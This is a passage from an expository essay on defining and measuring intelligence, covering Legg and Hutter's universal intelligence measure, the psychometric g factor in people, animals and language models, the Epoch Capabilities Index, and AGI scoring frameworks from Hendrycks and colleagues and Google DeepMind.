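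Any universal machine can simulate any other with the help of a translation program. Switching machines therefore changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of the translation program. For some purposes this is enough to make the choice unimportant, but a few bits can change the ranking of two agents. Suppose that another machine reverses the complexities in the example, so that A has complexity 3 and C has complexity 1:

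- Specialist: 0.125 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.275
- Generalist: 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.525

The generalist now wins easily, although neither agent has changed and no complexity has moved by more than two bits.

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem in 2007, but they expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that even AIXI can score near the bottom of the scale if the machine is chosen arbitrarily.

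Their proof uses an environment that gives no reward forever after if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after if it is any other. A program can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and one can construct a reference machine that gives it 99 per cent of the weight. With that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. All the ordinary environments remain in the sum at a hundredth of their former weight, as if each of their programs were about seven bits longer.

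The choice of machine also affects how AIXI behaves, because its initial beliefs depend on that choice. Leike and Hutter pick an arbitrary computable policy, such as doing nothing, and give a large weight to an environment that seems normal as long as the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. An AIXI with these beliefs does nothing as long as it expects that to bring more than some tiny reward. It never deviates, so it never finds out that the danger was imaginary. If the measure uses the same weights, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

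Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective". They agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would exclude them. One could require short programs that translate to and from some trusted machine, but then one would have to justify trusting that machine. The proofs do not show how much the ranking of agents varies among the simple machines that researchers would be likely to choose.

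### Turning the formula into a test

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and used each program as an environment. Each extra bit halves the probability of generating a program, so short programs come up more often and the sampling supplies the weights automatically.

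Legg and Veness discarded programs that took too long to respond. They ran every remaining program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero. Then they tested six agents. The simplest acted at random, and another only tracked the average reward for each action. Three were versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI.

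When the agents had 100,000 rounds in each environment, they ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected, with MC-AIXI first and the random agent last. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents because it learned slowly. Minor changes to the reference machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, did not change the overall pattern.

This is some evidence that the choice of machine matters less in practice than in the worst cases. But Legg and Veness tried only one basic machine and describe the result as a single data point. All six agents were also simple programs that their designers could rank in advance. Giving sensible results for very different kinds of agents, such as a person and a computer program, would be a harder test of a universal measure.

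Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed an "anytime" test for that purpose, meant for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast. It adjusts the difficulty of its environments to the examinee's level. The examiner can stop at any point and still have an estimate, though longer tests give more accurate ones. Each environment must be balanced, so that random behaviour scores zero on average, and the agent's actions must affect its reward, so that the test can distinguish better agents from worse ones. The test also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

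Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version to Q-learning and to 20 doctoral students and staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50. Each environment was a set of connected cells that the participant could move between. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. Participants had to work out which was which and then anticipate where Good would go. The characters' symbols were deliberately neutral, since a skull for Evil would have given people an advantage.

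Every participant made 350 moves across seven environments, which had three to nine cells. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1. People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.506). Both tended to do worse when the pattern was more complex. The correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

The comparison was not entirely even, because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on similar environments and kept the best. They had also dropped the adaptive part of the test and used a narrower range of environments than the theory requires. The experiment found no difference between the two, but with only 20 people it could not show that they were equally good.

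Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. Both explanations are plausible, but they rely on a prior judgement about who is more intelligent, which the test was supposed to replace. In 2007, by contrast, Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people might have little more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses.

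People might score far above Q-learning on a fuller test than the one in this experiment, but nobody has shown this yet. If they would not, then universal intelligence, however exact, differs from what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence".

### Optimisation power

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a simpler way to measure success in 2008. It requires a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them by how much the agent prefers them. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own ranking, as the one it achieved. The smaller their share of all the possible outcomes, the greater the agent's optimisation power:

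$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the actual one}}$$

Suppose that a courier can visit her customers in 1,024 different orders and picks the fourth fastest. Four orders, counting her own, are at least as fast as the one she picked, so her optimisation power is $\log_2(1024/4)=\log_2 256=8$ bits. If she had picked the second fastest, it would have been 9 bits, because each extra bit halves the number of orders that are at least as fast as the one chosen.

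The measure has the advantage of applying to a single result without requiring a reward signal. But it gives a strangely high score to a program that sorts 20 numbered cards. The cards can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and only one is correct, so the program achieves about 61 bits, far more than the courier. As Wang noted, a definition of intelligence that includes sorting programs is too broad.

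Yudkowsky took intelligence to be efficient optimisation across many domains, not optimisation power alone. This excludes the sorting program, which can only sort. But one then has to choose the domains and decide how to weight them, the same difficulty Legg and Hutter faced. Even within one domain, the result depends on how one counts outcomes. If the courier's list also included the 1,024 orders with a pointless detour added to each, and all of these were slower than her route, her score would rise by one bit even though her route was the same.

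Legg and Hutter disagree with Yudkowsky about whether efficiency is part of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent just for having a smaller brain. They also object to definitions such as Wang's, which include limited resources. If every real agent has limited resources, they argue, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and if some future machine didn't have such limits, it would be odd to deny that something so powerful was intelligent. Wang could reply that agents need intelligence only because their resources are limited.

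### Breadth without reflection

Universal intelligence makes the instrumental notion exact and adds breadth. An agent can score highly only if it earns a lot of reward across the environments that carry most of the weight. Under most natural choices of weights, this requires learning and adapting to unfamiliar situations.

The formula can't measure reflection on final goals, because the reward comes from the environment and the agent's goal is always to maximise it. Suppose someone playing the coin game decides that money isn't worth the trouble and guesses "none" every time to avoid further thought. She scores the same as a player who never noticed that one head is the most likely result, so the formula can't distinguish a player who rejects the goal from one who is bad at reaching it.

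Legg and Hutter had a good reason for placing the reward outside the agent. If an agent had complete control over its own reward, the perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs, and the score would become meaningless. They acknowledge that in people the reward seems to be internal, as when someone touches something hot and feels pain. They suggest that a more accurate model would include an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that turns the state of the environment into rewards. This would be closer to human psychology, but the agent would still be judged by rewards it had no authority to question.

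A designer could try to include reflection by rewarding it, for example by rewarding an agent for writing a thoughtful essay about whether its goals are worthwhile. AIXI would learn to write excellent essays if they earned enough reward, and it might argue persuasively that reward is worthless. It would still maximise reward, because the essay was only a means to that end. Yudkowsky's measure has the same limitation, since it takes the agent's ranking of outcomes as given.

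Legg and Hutter admit that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any objective, but they set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is reasonable for an agent that does nothing, but Müller and Cannon's example of a person who gives up counting sand is different. Her change of goal would be easy to observe and would greatly affect how she lived. If the environment kept rewarding her only for counting, however, her score would fall, and the better her reasons for stopping, the more that fall would misrepresent her general intelligence.

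## Is there one general ability in people, animals and AI models?

Legg and Hutter derived their measure of intelligence from a definition. Psychologists have mostly given many people many different tests instead, and looked for patterns in the scores. The most reliable pattern is that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

### Spearman's g

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904, using correlations to compare schoolchildren's results in several subjects. The correlation between two tests is 1 if scores on one rise exactly in line with scores on the other, negative if people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other, and 0 if there is neither tendency. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average across a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to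 0.50. It could have been negative, since people who spend their practice time on words might be expected to be worse with numbers.

Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general ability, g, and on something specific to that test. With factor analysis, the method that grew out of this idea, researchers look for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that would explain the correlations. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

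$$r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$$

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a test of continuing number series 0.7, and a test of mentally rotating shapes 0.6.

- Vocabulary and number series: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Vocabulary and rotation: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Number series and rotation: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

In practice, researchers know the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. For the vocabulary test, they can multiply its two correlations and divide by the correlation between the other two tests: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of its loading, 0.8. A squared loading is also the share of the variance in a test's scores (the differences between people) that g accounts for. That share is 64 per cent for vocabulary, 49 per cent for number series and 36 per cent for rotation, an average of about 50 per cent. In real sets of tests, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

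Three tests are too few to check the theory, because some set of loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. Suppose someone adds a jigsaw test with a loading of 0.5. It should correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with number series and 0.30 with rotation. If its correlation with rotation were 0.60 instead, the two tests would have to share something besides g, such as spatial ability.

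Real tests form many clusters like this. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges them in a hierarchy, with g at the top and about 16 broad abilities below it. These include short-term memory, visual processing and fluid reasoning, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Each broad ability covers several narrow ones, such as remembering a list of digits. The theory is based on more than a century of factor analyses. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the hierarchy to score AI systems and calls it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence.

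The g factor does well by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites evidence that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. It also depends little on which tests are used. When researchers compared independently constructed sets of tests, the resulting g scores correlated above 0.95.

### Why g is not an amount of intelligence

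Factor analysis uses only the differences between members of a group. If everyone in a country doubled their score on every test, the correlations and factor loadings would stay the same. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no correlations and therefore no g factor, although people could still reason as well as before.

An individual's score is limited too, because it only ranks the person against a comparison group. An IQ of 115 means that someone did better than about 84 per cent of that group. It doesn't measure an amount of intelligence the way a weight in kilograms measures an amount of matter, and it has no obvious meaning for an agent outside the group.

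A strong general factor therefore doesn't require broad ability. A group of systems that are all bad at everything can have one, if the systems that are least bad at one task are also the least bad at the others. Gignac and a colleague have proposed using "artificial general intelligence" for this pattern of correlations instead of for a human level of ability. That would match the psychological term, but very weak systems could then count as AGI, which is far from what most people mean.

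### The same correlations without a general ability

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes people to do well or badly on the tests. Spearman thought of this cause as "mental energy", and later psychologists have suggested mental processing speed or a particular brain network. Psychometric g is well established, but test scores can correlate without any such cause.

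Godfrey Thomson showed this in 1916. Suppose that the mind contains 10,000 tiny processes, and that being good at one makes a person no more likely to be good at any other. Each test uses a random selection of them, and a person's score is the number of selected processes that he or she is good at. Vocabulary uses 6,400, number series 4,900 and rotation 3,600. Vocabulary and number series will then share about 64 per cent of 4,900, or 3,136. To get the correlation, one divides the number of shared processes by the square root of the product of the two totals:

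$$\frac{3136}{\sqrt{6400\times 4900}}=\frac{3136}{5600}=0.56$$

The other two pairs correlate at 0.48 and 0.42, as in the example with g. A researcher who saw only the correlations would find the same loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but here a high loading means only that a test uses many processes.

Han van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2006, the mutualism model, in which abilities help one another to grow. A child who reads a lot learns new words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simple version with two abilities, the final level of each equals the child's own limit for it plus 0.3 times the final level of the other. If the limits are uncorrelated and vary equally, the final levels still have a correlation of 0.6/1.09, or about 0.55. In this model, the common factor results from development rather than causing it.

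Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's, but in it some processes are needed for many more tests than others. Nearly every difficult test requires people to control their attention and keep information in mind, while far fewer require them to imagine shapes. The widely used processes can also be bottlenecks. Someone who keeps losing track of a puzzle will fail to solve it, however good their spatial ability. In this theory, g is a summary of several such processes and not a process itself.

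Correlations from a single round of testing can't show which explanation is right, but studies that follow people over time might help. If mutualism is correct, a lasting improvement in reading should later improve other abilities. On Thomson's account, it should raise scores only on tests that use the same processes as reading.

### General factors in animals

Researchers have also found general factors in other species. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues reported giving 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way, telling stimuli apart and avoiding something unpleasant. The tasks made different demands on the animals' senses, movements and motivation. Mice that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and one factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variance, slightly less than is usual in people.

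The effect is sometimes smaller. In a 2016 study of 68 border collies, Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams tested how the dogs got round barriers, followed a pointing hand and chose between quantities of food. The general factor accounted for 17 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac also cite evidence of general factors in orangutans and deer.

An experimenter can't ask a mouse to try its best, so a common factor might come from motivation or temperament rather than cognition. A hungry animal will work harder on every task rewarded with food, and a timid one may do badly in any unfamiliar apparatus. Body weight and general activity explained little in Matzel's mice, but the mice that explored more also tended to learn better. Exploration might improve learning, good learners might explore more, or calmness might help with both.

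Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017. They concluded that it was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but that researchers still had to show that the statistical factor represented general intelligence, especially in primates. They also thought that general intelligence posed an evolutionary puzzle. In a commentary published with the review, Franck Ramus replied that there is no puzzle if general intelligence emerges from many abilities that each have their own advantages, because researchers then need to explain only how those abilities evolved.

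None of this lets us place mice and people on one scale, because the factor found in each species describes how members of that species differ from one another. Even if the two factors had the same kind of cause, comparing the species would require a separate analysis with tests fair to both.

### AI models as test subjects

The same methods work on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each model takes the place of a person, and the tests are benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) pointed out that this had only recently become feasible, because earlier there had been too few capable models. That early analysis identified three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

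Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. They began with 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies and kept 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, reading, common sense and factual knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. They had expected four broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy to appear below it, but that statistical model failed. After some adjustments, they settled on the general factor and one smaller factor for knowledge and reading.

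The general factor was stronger than in people, but this doesn't show that models have more of a general ability. Random error weakens correlations, and scores on longer tests contain less of it. Models don't get tired, so they can answer hundreds or thousands of questions per test. For the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests also had more in common than a full set of human tests would, because none of them measured spatial ability.

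Later analyses confirm that one dimension captures much of the variation. They include Krakauer's analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
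| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 or later | Principal components | About 50% |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, including variance specific to single tests. In the three-test example, g accounts for 50 per cent of the variance by factor analysis, but the main principal component of the same correlations accounts for about 66 per cent. The percentage also depends on which benchmarks are chosen, and Krakauer's five are a small sample of what models can do.

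### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best AI models quickly come to score near 100 per cent on a benchmark. The benchmark then no longer distinguishes them, and researchers move on to a harder one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines old and new benchmarks into a single scale, which lets researchers compare models that never took the same tests. By June 2026, Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks.

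Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model a capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and both have a slope of 2. A model with a capability of 2 should score 88 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one. A model with a capability of 3 should score 98 and 50 per cent. The hard benchmark therefore separates the two models by 38 percentage points, and the easy one by only 10.

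Ho and colleagues looked for the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. For the published index, Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a value means nothing by itself. An index of 150 does not mean that a model is as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 150.

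Ho and colleagues assume a single dimension of ability and then check how well it fits. They say that one number cannot capture everything a model can do, and that they chose it for simplicity. It works well as an approximation. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on average. But the errors form a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted.

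Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is better at mathematics than its overall level would suggest. But as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, the method scales every index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the indices can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for cybersecurity because the general index, which measures capability only on the tasks included in it, contained almost none.

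### An ability, or shared training and scale?

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two explanations of the common dimension. On the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs how well models do at apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. On the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

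If benchmark scores are correlated because of a deep ability, a model that does well on 41 benchmarks should also do well on an unfamiliar task, but if the correlation comes from separate efforts, the model may fail at anything its developers neglected. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators can measure how widely a model succeeds without assuming a hidden trait that explains its success. They are right about describing performance, but anyone who extrapolates to untested tasks needs some view about why the scores are correlated.

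AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks but cautions that comparing models from very different dates inflates such figures. To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each model's scores. The main component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent and all the correlations remained positive, so release dates do not fully explain the common factor.

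The general factor in AI models might reflect their size. Larger models have more parameters, the numbers that developers set by training. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that factor analysis of models often recovers little more than their size. In Kearns's alternative, size contributes to several capabilities, which determine the scores. This statistical model fitted the data better than standard factor analysis and removed the dominant factor.

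Kearns's result shows that we should not treat the dominant factor as a discovery about how models think when a known design choice could explain it. It does not show that large models lack a general ability. If people who practised chess for longer were better at every part of the game, practice would explain their skill, but the skill would still be real. Similarly, scale could produce a general ability, or it could improve many separate abilities at once.

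Shared training data is another possible explanation. Krakauer notes that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and work with known benchmarks in mind. A model trained on more of this text may do better at law, medicine and history because it has seen more about each, without reasoning better in general. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether they measured intelligence or achievement, as when a well-taught pupil does better on an exam than a cleverer one.

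The clearest sign of separate abilities is a smaller dimension in Epoch AI's data. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at working as agents, such as by operating a computer, but relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI called the dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the dimension was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI regards it as weak evidence for the contingent explanation.

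Krakauer also argues that the general factor has declined. The main component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance on five benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among models from the next six months. He attributes the change to specialisation. But each group had only seven models, and the earlier group included the lowest-scoring model in the analysis, which could have raised the correlations in that group by widening the range of scores. His statistical tests did not confirm a second factor in any period.

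He also subtracted the general factor and found that the remaining parts of the scores had an average correlation of −0.24, which he interprets as a sign that models gain some skills at the expense of others. The average is poor evidence for this. The general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs. Correlations between individual pairs of benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics and advanced science were still positively correlated, as were school arithmetic and programming, which suggests clusters of ability below the general factor.

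A better test would be to give models a task unlike anything in their training and see whether their general scores predict which ones do well. Epoch AI suggests this but points out that outsiders don't know what the training data contained. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports using a single score as a rough summary of tested performance, but not the claim that models have one underlying ability.

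### What g leaves out

Factor analysis can find only what the tests measure. Intelligence tests and AI benchmarks score answers to set tasks, so a general factor extracted from them describes success at tasks that someone else has chosen. This applies even to the abilities that sound most reflective, such as planning, which Hendrycks and colleagues' version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy describes as devising a sequence of actions "to achieve a specific goal". None of their ten broad abilities requires asking whether the goal is worth achieving. Ilić and Gignac mention that some researchers think true intelligence includes self-awareness and the ability to improve through self-evaluation, and say that they assessed neither.

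A psychologist could add a test of reflection on goals. She might ask people what they most want, give them the best arguments against it and judge how well they respond. Scoring would be difficult, since changing one's mind is not always the better response, and fluent talkers might do well without taking the question seriously. But if she solved these problems and found a correlation of 0.5 with g, people who did better on other tests would also tend to be better at examining their goals.

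This correlation would describe differences between people, who have similar brains, needs and upbringings. Whatever produced it in them might be missing in a machine. A language model could have the highest general score of any model and still never question a goal, even if high scores and questioning goals usually went together in models.

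## Can tests built on human abilities measure AI systems?

A general factor ranks AI models only against one another, so even the highest-ranked model could be less capable than any person. To compare models with people, researchers can take a list of human abilities and check how many a model has.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI system at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They turned the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy into ten domains worth 10 points each, so a system with every ability in those domains scores 100. Many of the tasks are easy for an adult. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

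| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Say whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
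| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a story from yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat pattern that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
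| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, quotes a total of 58 for GPT-5, probably from an earlier version of the same paper.

Nearly two thirds of the 30-point gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Three domains showed no gain. In one of them, memory retrieval, both models scored 0 out of 4 points for avoiding made-up answers. A model asked what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, for example, should answer that he never fought there. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning, rhythm, and working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its guesses.

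The lowest score was for long-term memory storage, where neither model could learn something new and remember it on another day. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. Users can work around it by giving the model all the relevant documents again each time, or by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", because they use a strength to cover a weakness. They think rereading everything is too slow and expensive for work that builds up over weeks.

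These scores are for two models, and later systems may have different strengths and weaknesses. The scoring also depends partly on judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and they expect that different graders may reach different totals.

A score of 100 per cent requires mastery of every domain, which is more than a university degree requires. A deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, though nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Modest changes to the weights make little difference to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Leaving out hearing and speed altogether would raise GPT-4 from 27 to 30 per cent and GPT-5 from 57 to 60. The method of combining the ten domain scores matters much more.

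### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

A system that scores 100 per cent in nine domains and 0 in a tenth, long-term memory storage, can't remember anything from one day to the next. Yet its average is 90 per cent, which sounds close to human level. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend publishing the score for every domain along with the total.

Fourati objects that an ordinary average lets brilliance in one domain make up for complete failure in another. He proposes a family of averages that differ in how severely they punish weak scores. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, the formula is

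$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p=1$ this is the ordinary (arithmetic) average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which one gets by multiplying the $n$ scores and taking the $n$th root. With $p=-1$ it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. If nine domains are at 100 per cent, the result depends on the tenth as follows:

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
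|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati's own measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. It gives about 36 per cent to the system with nine perfect scores and a zero. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24.

The stricter averages are too sensitive to scores near zero. The geometric mean falls from 63 per cent to 0 when the weakest score drops from 1 per cent to 0, a difference that few tests could detect reliably. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation stable, so he reports a geometric mean of 16 per cent for GPT-5, although the exact value is 0. If he had chosen a number a thousand times smaller, he would have reported 8 per cent.

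He points out that GPT-5 scored 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, which is closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because a model's percentage score on a benchmark depends on how hard the benchmark's designers made the questions.

His better argument is that abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory limits reasoning, and nobody can learn much without long-term memory. But how much a weakness matters also depends on the task. A system can solve a mathematics problem in one session without remembering the day before, but it could hardly run a laboratory for a year without such memory. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 per cent and its geometric mean from 0 to 54 per cent. The arithmetic mean is the better guide to how the system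 would do on the mathematics problem, and the geometric mean is the better guide to how it would do in the laboratory.

### Google DeepMind's framework

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) set out a different list, of ten faculties, for Google DeepMind. They argue that earlier proposals did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but recommend measuring it separately.

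They propose to evaluate a system in three stages:

1. Test it on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it can't have seen, and have an independent party check the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

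The result is a profile of ten percentages, with no total score. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and that a system that lags people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

This is a demanding standard, because most people are below the median in something. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them (½ multiplied by itself ten times). Human abilities are correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still well under half. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still be as general as most people in the sample.

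How well an AI system does on a test can depend on whether its tools count as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues want to test AI systems together with their built-in tools, and they don't care how a system stores information as long as it can keep track of it. By that standard, a chatbot that keeps notes on each conversation might do well on memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues might call the notes a contortion. But Burnell and colleagues recognize that a test of historical knowledge no longer measures memory if the system can search the internet during the test. They say the people in the sample should at least have the same tools.

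In this framework, metacognition means knowing about one's own thinking and being able to monitor and control it. It does not include reflection on final goals, though the word might suggest that. A system with good metacognition knows what it is bad at, notices its mistakes and has well-calibrated confidence, so about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. It also knows its own habits and can change how it studies when it is not learning.

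Executive functions are the abilities that direct behaviour towards goals. They include setting goals and keeping to them, planning, resisting habitual responses, switching between tasks and choosing what to do when goals conflict. Someone who wants both to save money and to travel uses this last ability when she decides on a cheaper holiday, and she can do so without asking whether either goal is worth having. A system could therefore get top marks on tests of metacognition and executive functions without ever evaluating its final goals. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's values and its willingness to take risks for separate study, because these concern what the system tends to do rather than what it can do.

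The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones. Good tests did not yet exist for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so Google DeepMind held a competition to create them, with $200,000 in prizes. It planned to announce the winners on 1 June 2026 (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*).

### What does a human test measure in a machine?

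A test has construct validity if it measures what its designers say it measures. A test can be valid in this sense for people but not for machines. One of the easiest tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues set is to fill in the missing letter in "do_r". An adult who couldn't do this probably couldn't write a decent paragraph, so the task is informative about human literacy. GPT-4 got no points for tasks with letters but full marks for writing. Language models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, and GPT-4 had trouble identifying the letters within them, so the task measured a peculiarity of how it takes in text.

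The opposite mistake is to assume that a high score implies the abilities that usually go with it in people. If a law student passes the bar exam, she can probably also follow what a worried client is telling her, because she has learned both the law and how to understand people over the course of her life. A model that passes has learned differently, so one would have to test separately how well it talks to clients.

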